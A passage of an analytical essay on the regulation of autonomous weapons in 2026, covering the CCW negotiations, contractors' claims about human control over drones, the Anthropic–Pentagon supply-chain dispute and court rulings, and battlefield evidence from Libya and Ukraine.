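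The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed exact wording for two additions to the Geneva text. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also thinks police forces, criminals and armed groups might acquire them.

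This ban would require a human in the loop to select the target in attacks aimed at people, but would still allow weapons to select tanks by themselves. Drones could therefore still attack soldiers selected by an operator. The distinction makes practical sense because a tank is easier to recognise than a person's intention to surrender, and civilians almost never drive tanks. An opponent could object that a tank's crew would be killed too.

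The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how somebody uses them or where they are. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A drone trained to attack the bus while it carried troops might later kill its civilian passengers.

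Under this second limit, an army's drones would need an operator's approval to attack lorries carrying ammunition, however many the enemy was using, which would give the enemy a reason to use lorries. The patrol aircraft's missile launcher would remain a permissible target for autonomous attack, but a timber lorry fitted with rockets might not, and a cautious designer would leave that judgment to a person. The ICRC notes that earlier Geneva drafts contained this limit and that it had been dropped by July.

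### The text of September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report is not binding, but it contains "elements of an instrument", meaning possible contents for a future agreement.

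The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, read out the group's understanding of the definition before the adoption that evening, which took place without a vote. The definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, not what its designers intended, and the group had rejected proposals based on purpose. The patrol aircraft would therefore fall within the definition if its software could select and attack targets alone, even if its owners always required consent. The American semi-autonomous category, by contrast, depends on intention. It remains unclear whether a system still has the capability if a software lock blocks it.

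The chair's reading resembles American policy on groups of targets. The definition excludes a weapon that attacks a specific group people have identified, such as a particular formation, but includes one that is given only a class of targets and whose software picks the individual objects. A drone sent to attack any radar in a given area therefore falls within the definition, but the distinction doesn't settle the case of drones sent against ten tanks that scatter before the drones arrive.

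The wording on human control changed several times. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records a November 2024 draft that would have prohibited the use of weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The September 2026 text uses "control and human judgment".

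The new phrase applies "human" to the judgment but no longer to the control, so someone could argue that software may exercise the control. Greece said it preferred the old wording but could accept the new one because the text "clarifies that such control is exercised by humans", according to a United Nations transcript. Italy's delegate said the following week that people could exercise the control and judgment "directly or indirectly". A commander who sets the limits before launch and does nothing afterwards could therefore claim to have exercised both.

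In den Bosch described the purpose of the requirement as ensuring "compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict", which makes human control a means of obeying existing law. Turkey insists that the requirement adds no new legal standard. Campaigners, however, want human control to be an obligation in its own right, so that an attack without it would be unlawful even if it hit only soldiers.

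Several supporters of stricter rules accepted the text with regret. In a statement to the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft then under discussion or a stronger one, and to keep its paragraph on human control. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from 3 September, the day before adoption. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted that some of the practical guidance on applying human judgment and control was missing. France said the text still left out several subjects, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

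That last omission matters because indirect control depends on the limits staying fixed. If a commander confines a drone to a five-kilometre square but its software can extend the square when it finds no targets, the commander has approved little more than a starting point. A rule that only a person may widen the square would be easy to test and would not slow reactions to a missile.

### How the November conference ended

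Governments disagreed over what to do with the text. At the September preparatory meeting, Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate. Switzerland also wanted a binding agreement but was open to combining binding and non-binding parts. France would accept negotiations but was willing to compromise. India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising the technology. China asked for a mandate acceptable to all.

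The United States praised the new definition and the paragraphs on human judgment, but said experts still had to clarify how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs another review. It suggested more meetings each year, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These steps could be useful, since few governments have published how they apply their standards, but they would also let a government take part for years without accepting a new obligation.

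The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and was due to end on the 20th, but ran until after four o'clock the next morning. According to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so the majority could not outvote the opponents.

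The compromise gives the expert group two years to work out an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding agreement was "still open; it's not closed", according to Anews. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

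The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations on an instrument the month before. That number overstates support for a strict treaty, because a state can favour negotiating an instrument without agreeing that it should be binding or that it should ban weapons that target people. The number of states that supported binding rules in Geneva, roughly 100, is probably a better measure of that support.

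Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that accepted it, so Russia's drones would face no new restriction if Russia stayed out. States that joined would still have to write the rules into their orders and contracts, and manufacturers selling to them would have to build weapons that complied. A non-binding text could have some of the same effect if defence ministries adopted it, but they could abandon it under pressure without breaking a treaty.

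Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s after the CCW failed to agree a ban. Outside the CCW, supporters could write stricter rules without a Russian or American veto. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September that splitting the discussions across several forums could deepen divisions, and South Korea stressed the need to bring in all the major states. Several European states have left the mine-ban treaty because of threats from Russia, as ThePrint notes, and a ban on autonomous weapons could come under the same strain if its members thought they were about to fight a country that had never signed it.

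## What contractors and AI suppliers say about human control

Even a binding rule on human consent would take effect only through a weapon's software, its manual and its users' orders. Manufacturers write the software and usually much of the manual, and their public statements are often the best evidence outsiders have of how a weapon works. In many of these statements, manufacturers promise "supervision" or "command" without saying which act a person controls, what stops the weapon from acting alone, whether the buyer can change that safeguard, or what happens when the radio link fails.

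### Who fires, according to the makers

In the YFQ-44A missile test of July 2026, Anduril's Lattice software carried out an operator's order to engage. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, describes Lattice in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) as an operating system through which one person directs a team of unmanned vehicles. The operator states an aim, such as guarding a stretch of coast, and Lattice breaks it into tasks for each vehicle. Mako calls this a human-on-the-loop design, but also writes that the AI only proposes actions and "does not independently authorize or execute lethal force".

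As the terms are usually used, these two descriptions conflict, because software that only proposes force has to wait for the operator's answer. They are compatible if the operator is on the loop for flying, searching and sorting targets, and in the loop for firing. In that case, the "on the loop" label understates the operator's control over firing, the most important step, and anyone who relied on it would put the aircraft in the wrong US category.

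Mako describes Shield AI's Hivemind in nearly the same words but omits "or execute". It says the AI proposes courses of action and does not independently authorise lethal force. The omission may be accidental, but "authorise" alone is a weak assurance, because a company could say that software firing under preset conditions is only executing an authorisation that a person gave an hour earlier.

The Lieber Institute reports that the operator of Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software can intervene in real time, and that the software carries out tasks only within the operator's intent. Mako concludes that this lets a commander judge distinction and proportionality. His evidence is the four-hour flight of February 2026 on General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which did not fire a missile until November. The flight can show that Sidekick follows commands, but it is little evidence of how the software handles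 consent to fire. General Atomics' announcement of the November shot did not mention an operator.

The Turkish firm STM states that a human operator carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes, while Baykar, also Turkish, has not said who approved the Kizilelma's missile shots. Even if Baykar clearly stated that a human authorised an attack, it might be referring to an approval given before take-off, which Turkey's position in Geneva would allow.

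In the table, "claimed" means the company or someone describing its product has stated the point, and "demonstrated" means a publicly reported test showed it. "Undisclosed" means the statements compared here omit it, though a contract or manual may cover it.

| System and maker | What a person controls | What enforces this | Can the customer change it? | If the link fails | US category on this description |
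|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altius (Anduril) | The final call to engage or abort: claimed | Both design and procedure: claimed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Semi-autonomous if it cannot attack without consent, otherwise operator-supervised |
| YFQ-44A with Lattice (Anduril) | The order to engage: demonstrated, against a digital target | Software that only proposes force: claimed | Replacing the mission software: demonstrated. Changing the consent rule: undisclosed | Undisclosed | Semi-autonomous |
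| Hivemind (Shield AI) | Authorising lethal force: claimed | The software's design: claimed | As for Lattice | Safety monitors keep working in degraded conditions: claimed. Attacks: undisclosed | Depends on the aircraft, but probably semi-autonomous |
| YFQ-42A with Sidekick (General Atomics, Collins Aerospace) | Mission-level commands: demonstrated. Weapon release: undisclosed by the makers | Undisclosed | Using other makers' mission software: claimed. Changing the consent rule: undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unclear |
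| Kizilelma (Baykar) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unclear |
| Kargu-2 (STM) | Precision strikes: claimed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Disputed since its use in Libya | Semi-autonomous |

In the July test, an operator gave the YFQ-44A an order before it fired, but the test did not show that the aircraft would have held fire without one. To show that, testers would have to present the aircraft with a valid target, withhold the order, and publish the result.

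The US Air Force may also be able to change what Lattice permits by replacing it. The service owns the standard interface that connects mission software to its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and the February flights showed that it can switch programs in the air. If a consent rule exists only in one company's mission program, replacing that program removes the rule. The rule would be more durable in a part that stays on the aircraft, such as the flight software or the electronics that supply power to the missile. The Air Force says that weapon release remains with a human operator, but has not said which component enforces this.

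### Altius, on the loop and in it

The Altius 600 and 700 are Anduril drones that can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. Just Security reports that the company has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop". But in a 2023 interview that the article cites, Anduril's chief executive described a more restrictive practice, in which the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort once the Altius has identified a possible target.

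If an Altius finds the missile launcher under the trees just after its operator has fainted, the drone dives under the marketed arrangement because nobody has stopped it. The arrangement described in the interview requires someone to agree first, so the drone would not dive. The drone and its software could be identical in both cases except for one default setting.

Just Security concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one, "by system design and standard operating procedure". The classification depends on which of these does the work:

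- If the software contains no way to attack without consent, the drone cannot engage targets alone and is semi-autonomous.
- If the software has an unsupervised mode that its makers intend for use, the Pentagon treats the drone as autonomous when deciding whether it needs senior approval, even if an operator normally switches that mode off.
- If only a unit's standing orders require consent, the drone is capable of attacking alone. It meets the definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, although its owners can argue that they intend it to attack only what an operator selects.

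The last two versions would probably need the senior review if the Pentagon bought them for attack missions, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defensive ones. The first version would not need it. The definition in the Geneva text of September 2026 is based on what a system can do, and would also cover the last two.

Anduril has commercial reasons to use both descriptions. "On the loop" suggests speed and a small crew, and "the operator makes the final call" reassures the public and may spare the buyer a senior review. Just Security similarly writes that contractors often describe products in whatever terms win contracts.

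Requiring a human to make the final call also conflicts with another of the drone's selling points. Anduril advertises teams of such systems under a single operator, but if several drones found targets at once, the operator could not respond to all of them promptly. A commander in a hurry would then want the on-the-loop arrangement rather than the one the chief executive described.

The interview is good evidence that Anduril considered a human decision necessary in 2023. It is weaker evidence of how an Altius works today, after three years of software changes, or of what it does if jamming begins before the operator has answered. Foreign sales add further uncertainty because the Pentagon's directive does not bind other countries' armies.

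### Can good design secure lawful use?

Mako thinks manufacturers can reduce the risk of unlawful attacks through what he calls "compliance by design". Under this approach, lawyers review the system before it enters service, engineers turn legal rules into safeguards such as area limits and abort functions, and the company documents the work so that reviewers can follow it. He contrasts this with leaving the operator to apply the law at the moment of attack.

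Traceable logs are one of the better arguments for the approach. Suppose the patrol aircraft destroys a timber lorry that its software had labelled a launcher. A good log would record the software version, the label and score it gave, the image the operator saw, and how many seconds passed before consent. Investigators could then tell whether to correct the classifier, the training or the commander's instructions. Data from simulations and test flights can also help lawyers before the weapon enters service, by showing how it behaves across many situations.

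Suppliers' other main argument is that the system's behaviour is bounded. Mako reports that Hivemind uses several independent runtime-assurance monitors, which keep the aircraft within set limits even if its main software behaves unexpectedly. Weapons reviewers have to decide whether using a weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", and limits leave fewer circumstances to consider. For example, a drone that cannot leave a five-kilometre square of open sea is much easier to assess than one that can fly anywhere within its battery range.

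Engineers can enforce a boundary or a minimum height because they can express it as a number. They have no comparable measurement for whether a person is surrendering or whether a strike would cause excessive harm. Mako suggests that runtime limits help commanders judge proportionality, but the help is indirect, because a commander can learn from the limits where the aircraft can go but not whether civilians are in a house near the target.

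He also credits Lattice with an interface that combines all the sensor data on one screen, so that operators can verify its recommendations quickly. An operator who uses that screen to confirm a target is checking Lattice's conclusion against Lattice's own summary of the evidence, so if the software has merged the tracks of two vehicles, the screen will show only one.

Mako lists several obstacles in his second article, including proprietary code. Reviewers who cannot inspect an algorithm can still test it on thousands of images and count its mistakes, but they may not be able to predict how it will handle a vehicle missing from those images. Seeing a neural network's source code would not help them much, because the network's behaviour depends on a huge set of learned numbers. They would learn more from the training data, where they might notice, for example, that there were no timber lorries.

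Frequent updates can also outpace review. Suppose a maker issues a new version every week and a thorough review takes ten days. After a year the maker has issued 52 versions and a single review team has finished 36. The air force must either fly unreviewed software or wait for a version that the maker has already replaced. Reviewing only the changes that affect targeting could miss side effects, because retraining a network to recognise trucks in snow may also alter how it recognises trucks in sand.

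Customer settings may be the most serious limit on a maker's assurances about human control. The maker's tests and legal documents describe the weapon as delivered. If the buyer can lower the confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.6, widen the permitted area or turn off the need for consent, those documents may no longer describe the weapon in use. Makers can discourage such changes by requiring two people to unlock a setting and by logging every change. But the buyer owns the log and may refuse to show it to anyone after a disputed strike.

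Built-in safeguards therefore make it easier to use a system lawfully and to trace mistakes, but only if the customer wants to do both. To restrict an unwilling customer, a supplier needs a contract term that prohibits the use or a product that blocks it. Anthropic relied on both, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's Claude is the language model that helps rank targets in the Pentagon's Maven system. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account, in which the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

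Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on the appeal court's opinion, gives the dates of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

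The restriction on autonomous warfare left much military work unaffected. Claude could apparently rank targets for an officer to approve, so an officer who hurriedly approved a wrong one would not have breached either limit. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. The two sides were arguing more about future permission than about any existing weapon.

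The Pentagon and Anthropic also describe the limits differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". Those limits are much broader than the two restrictions Anthropic says remained, though Michael may have been describing the company's earlier or standard terms. His view carries particular weight because he is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

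Michael reasoned that nearly every company in the Pentagon's supply chain helps develop weapons, so a model they cannot use for weapons endangers the chain. This is a good reason to buy a different model, but it does not show that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Much of the litigation was about whether the law required the Pentagon to show that.

### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code concerns the danger that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system, while section 4713 of title 41 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this difference let the courts reach opposite results on the same facts.

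In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation on 26 March. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. On 27 August she issued a final ruling for Anthropic on free speech, due process and administrative law grounds. SiliconANGLE reports that one of the Pentagon's stated grounds was the company's increasing hostility in the press, and that shortly before the ban officials had suggested Anthropic might be essential to national security. Lin nevertheless wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", MeriTalk reports.

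The appeal court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". The majority held that the statute applies based on what a supplier does, whatever its motive. It could apply even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery, because the model's training alone could limit what the military did with it.

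Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She has a point about the ordinary meaning of sabotage, since a saboteur hides the defect. The majority could answer that a refusal in the middle of a battle does the same damage whether or not the supplier announced it. But the Pentagon knew about these two limits beforehand and could have planned around them.

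The majority's reading might also apply to weapon makers. Suppose a company builds a drone that cannot dive without an operator's consent, and the Pentagon later wants a version that can. If the company refuses, it too has built in a restriction that blocks a function the department considers authorised. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor". That may be an exaggeration, because the judges were dealing with a model already in use and a live contract dispute. Still, a maker that practises compliance by design now has a reason to get the customer's written agreement to each safeguard.

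Anthropic asked the full appeal court for that rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case.

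For now, the California injunction blocks the first designation, while the second designation lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Other federal agencies may still use Claude. According to Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Neither court has decided whether a private company should limit how a government uses force.

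### The White House's rule for suppliers

NSPM-11, the White House's June memorandum on AI in national security, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no commercial entity can prevent the use of an AI system that military personnel depend on. Suppliers must also be unable to disable or degrade such a system, or to materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two of the president's advisers.

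The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is very likely the intention, given the dispute with Anthropic, but the text does not mention usage limits. A contract term against autonomous weapons lets a supplier object legally but not switch anything off. Training a model to refuse targeting requests comes closer to "prevent use of". The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" also suggest that one refusal in one negotiation would not be enough.

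The rule has some advantages for human control. A maker that cannot change a fielded system without approval cannot quietly alter the targeting software after lawyers have reviewed it. The Pentagon also understandably fears that a supplier could disable its drones during a war. But a company that discovers its software mistaking buses for launchers cannot correct the fault until the government agrees, and it may be unable to stop a customer from continuing to use the faulty version.

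### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit point to close relationships between the military and OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026).

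The fact that a company signed a contract does not show exactly what it conceded. Newer contracts probably contain some version of "any lawful use" because of Hegseth's January order. Such a clause restricts autonomous weapons only as far as American law and policy do at the time. Directive 3000.09 currently allows them if senior officials approve, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking its suppliers. A developer could therefore publicly oppose autonomous weapons and still have no contractual means of objecting to one.

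Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, their competitor. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief they filed in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. It also lists one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, so people with military experience were divided too.

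### Who should set the limit?

One argument for leaving the decision to the state is that elected governments answer for wars and commanders answer for attacks, while software companies answer for neither. Rifle manufacturers, similarly, are not expected to write the rules of engagement. Commanders also need to know before a battle what their equipment will do. If a targeting system combined models from four suppliers, each with its own prohibitions, it could do only what all four allowed, and a policy change by any one of them could halt it.

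Suppliers can reply that they know best where their products fail. An aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum speed according to what the wings can withstand, and an air force cannot raise that limit by order. If a developer's tests show that its model confuses lorries with launchers too often to choose targets unsupervised, restricting that use is as much an engineering recommendation as an ethical one. This argument supports a limit that the supplier ties to test results and lifts when the results improve. It gives less support to a permanent refusal, which needs a moral justification. A company may have a good justification, but it has no special expertise in the moral question.

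Suppliers also point out that "lawful" is a weak safeguard when the customer interprets the law. To justify distrusting Anthropic, government lawyers argued before Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department has limited ability to evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). If the department cannot properly evaluate Claude, it presumably has the same difficulty with the models that replace it, which makes a supplier's warning about an unsuitable use more important.

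Supplier limits have so far done little to keep people in control of weapons. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was close to moving its classified work to other companies' models. Anthropic's refusal may have changed whose software the military uses but not what it may do with that software. Suppliers can also relax their own limits. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, and since November it has had public shareholders who may want the Pentagon's business back. A supplier without close competitors could achieve more, although that much private power over a country's defence would be uncomfortable.

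In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that Congress should set the limits, rather than AI laboratories, the executive or the courts. He wants it to write the revised rules on autonomous weapons into defence legislation. In the same paper, Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, supports keeping responsibility within a human chain of command. However, he doubts that people will trust the Trump administration to respect the checks on it, and questions how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology.

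Nguyen's answer seems the best of the four. A statute would bind the Pentagon and apply to every supplier equally, and a future defence secretary could not remove it with a memo. Suppliers could still help by publishing what their systems can do reliably and what those systems do when the link fails, since Congress would struggle to write sensible limits without it.

Congress may find it harder to obtain contractors' correspondence with the Pentagon about human control. Crowell & Moring report that on 20 November President Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. Contractors must also withhold any communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. A committee that asks Anduril for its correspondence with the Pentagon about the Altius's default setting might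 need the administration's permission to read it.

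## What happened to human control in recent wars

Combat provides some evidence of how armies set up these weapons once an enemy jams their radio links. This evidence is usually poorer than data from a test flight, because the weapon destroys itself, its users keep any logs secret, and both sides have reasons to exaggerate. The disputes over Gaza and Minab concern how carefully people reviewed software-generated proposals, whereas in the cases below, weapons may have attacked under software control without any such review.

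| Case | Who chose the area | Who chose the target | Could anyone stop the attack? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, from the early 1990s | The crew that launched it | The drone, among radars | Probably not, in the original version | Public descriptions of the design |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Forces of the Tripoli government | Disputed | Disputed | A few sentences from a UN panel, and the maker's denial |
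| Ukrainian quadcopters, 2024 | Ukrainian forces | Software, among anything it met | Apparently not | A drone maker's word |
| V2U, from February 2025 | Russian forces | Reportedly software | Apparently not, without a radio link | Ukrainian intelligence's examination of a captured drone |
| Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Ukrainian planners | Operators | Probably, while the link lasted | Accounts that rest largely on Ukraine's word |
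| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Russian operators, who chose a gas station | Reportedly software, among objects there | Apparently not | Wreckage, code and radio silence, as Ukrainians describe them |

### A drone that attacks radars

Israel Aerospace Industries designed the Harpy to destroy air-defence radars. The crew send it to an area where they expect to find some. It circles there until its receiver picks up a transmission that matches the target type, then dives at the source. The crew choose the area and the type of target, but not the individual radar.

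A weapon can pick out a radar with a radio receiver, without a camera or neural network. A radar has to transmit to be useful, and its frequency and pulse pattern help to identify it, but the receiver cannot detect who is standing beside the radar. Matching a signal to a stored list takes far less computing than telling a launcher from a timber lorry in a photograph, so engineers could automate the choice of radars as targets decades before the choice of vehicles.

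A government that promised never to let a machine choose a target would therefore give up a kind of weapon that has existed for more than thirty years. But the Harpy is poor evidence of how well software can recognise people or vehicles by sight.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, lists a Harpy among the weapons transferred to the Tripoli government's forces in breach of it. Public argument about the report has centred instead on the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes.

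### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

In March 2020 the Tripoli government began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that supply convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to the operator.

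The "or" matters because the government's side also had Turkish TB-2s, remotely piloted aircraft that might have carried out any particular attack. The sentence about the data link could describe either a drone that follows a lorry an operator has marked on the screen, even if the link breaks, or a drone that searches for a lorry by itself. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests the second, but it is closer to a slogan than to a technical finding.

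The panel also did not state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. A news article reproduced in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* interprets the panel as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the panel's text, that phrase follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and most naturally refers to their loss. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems killed people.

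The claim that Kargu-2 drones attacked Libyan forces in autonomous mode is thinly sourced. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* reported that a footnote traced it to one confidential source. But that footnote follows a later sentence about jamming, though it might cover the whole paragraph. A broader note lists confidential military sources, UN mission reporting, think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media, without linking any of them to the Kargu-2. According to the French defence site Theatrum Belli, the panel worked mostly remotely because of the war and the pandemic. The site doubts that anyone could establish that the drones were fully autonomous without equipment to intercept their radio traffic.

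The EurAsian Times reported that STM's chief executive denied that the drone attacks autonomously and insisted on "a manual operator pressing a button". Yet STM's website described an autonomous mode, according to Aviation Week, and The Independent reports that the company said the drone used machine learning "to select and engage targets". These statements are compatible if the software proposes an object and the operator then presses the button, or if the button merely launches the drone. STM had a commercial interest in both the advertisement and the denial, and it may not know what soldiers in Libya did with its product.

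The panel's report is good evidence that Kargu-2s reached Libya and weak evidence that their software chose targets there.

### Following a target and choosing one

Jamming is the main reason drones in Ukraine carry more software. An operator who steers a drone by radio has to receive its video and send it commands. Both signals tend to weaken as the drone descends behind trees or buildings, and a jammer beside the target is strongest at close range. The link is therefore likely to break in the last few hundred metres, when steering matters most.

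The usual remedy for a lost radio link is software that follows a target. The operator flies the drone until a vehicle appears on the screen, then marks it. The software tracks the vehicle by comparing successive camera images and steers the drone towards it, so the drone can finish the attack without the link. The operator has still chosen the vehicle. Software that chooses targets itself searches the video for anything that matches a class, such as "military truck" or "person".

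Software that follows a target picked by an operator can run on the same computer as software that picks targets itself. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the *New York Times* investigation into the Zaporizhzhia strike, reports that until recently the Russian and Ukrainian armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to follow targets that operators had picked. Some Ukrainian systems go somewhat further, and the news agency UNIAN, relaying earlier *New York Times* reporting, lists navigation, target recognition and pursuit among the functions that drones now perform by themselves. One type, the Bumblebee, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025. Software that recognises a target does not necessarily choose it, since it may only draw a box around the target and wait for the operator.

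The timing of a strike is a separate decision from the choice of target. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, describes three Ukrainian drones that flew to a Russian position at night and coordinated with one another to set the time of the strike. If people had selected that position, as the account implies, the software set the timing but did not choose the target.

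Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields, counts as "following" because operators picked the final targets. Leaving that choice to people was unusually easy because parked aircraft do not move and look quite unlike anything civilian nearby. Just Security reports that the drones could also prioritise targets by camera, so it is unclear what a drone would have done if it had lost its link before the operator picked a target. Although Ukraine had good reason to publicise the operation, it had little reason to disclose how the drones were set to respond in that case.

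### The V2U and the limits of taking a drone apart

Russia's V2U, a loitering munition, is the first weapon in this war that Ukrainian intelligence publicly described as choosing its own targets. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* dates its combat use from February 2025. When Ukraine's military intelligence agency took one apart, it found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, on a Chinese circuit board.

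The agency also reported that the drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. According to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, the agency thinks Russia adopted this method because Ukraine so often jams satellite navigation. Jammed satellite navigation is a different problem from a broken radio link. Solving it does not require software that chooses targets, since a drone could use the photographs to reach a fixed point and explode there.

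The computer is therefore good evidence that the V2U can process video, but weak evidence of what its software does with that video. Ukrainian investigators have found Jetson Orins in several other Russian weapons, including a cruise missile, and the module could be used for navigation, recognition or both. The claim that the Shahed MS001, an upgraded long-range attack drone, identifies targets by itself comes from one Ukrainian general's LinkedIn post, reported by Tom's Hardware. The post ended by complaining about Ukraine's slow procurement, so he had a motive to make the drone sound formidable.

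### Ukraine's own tests

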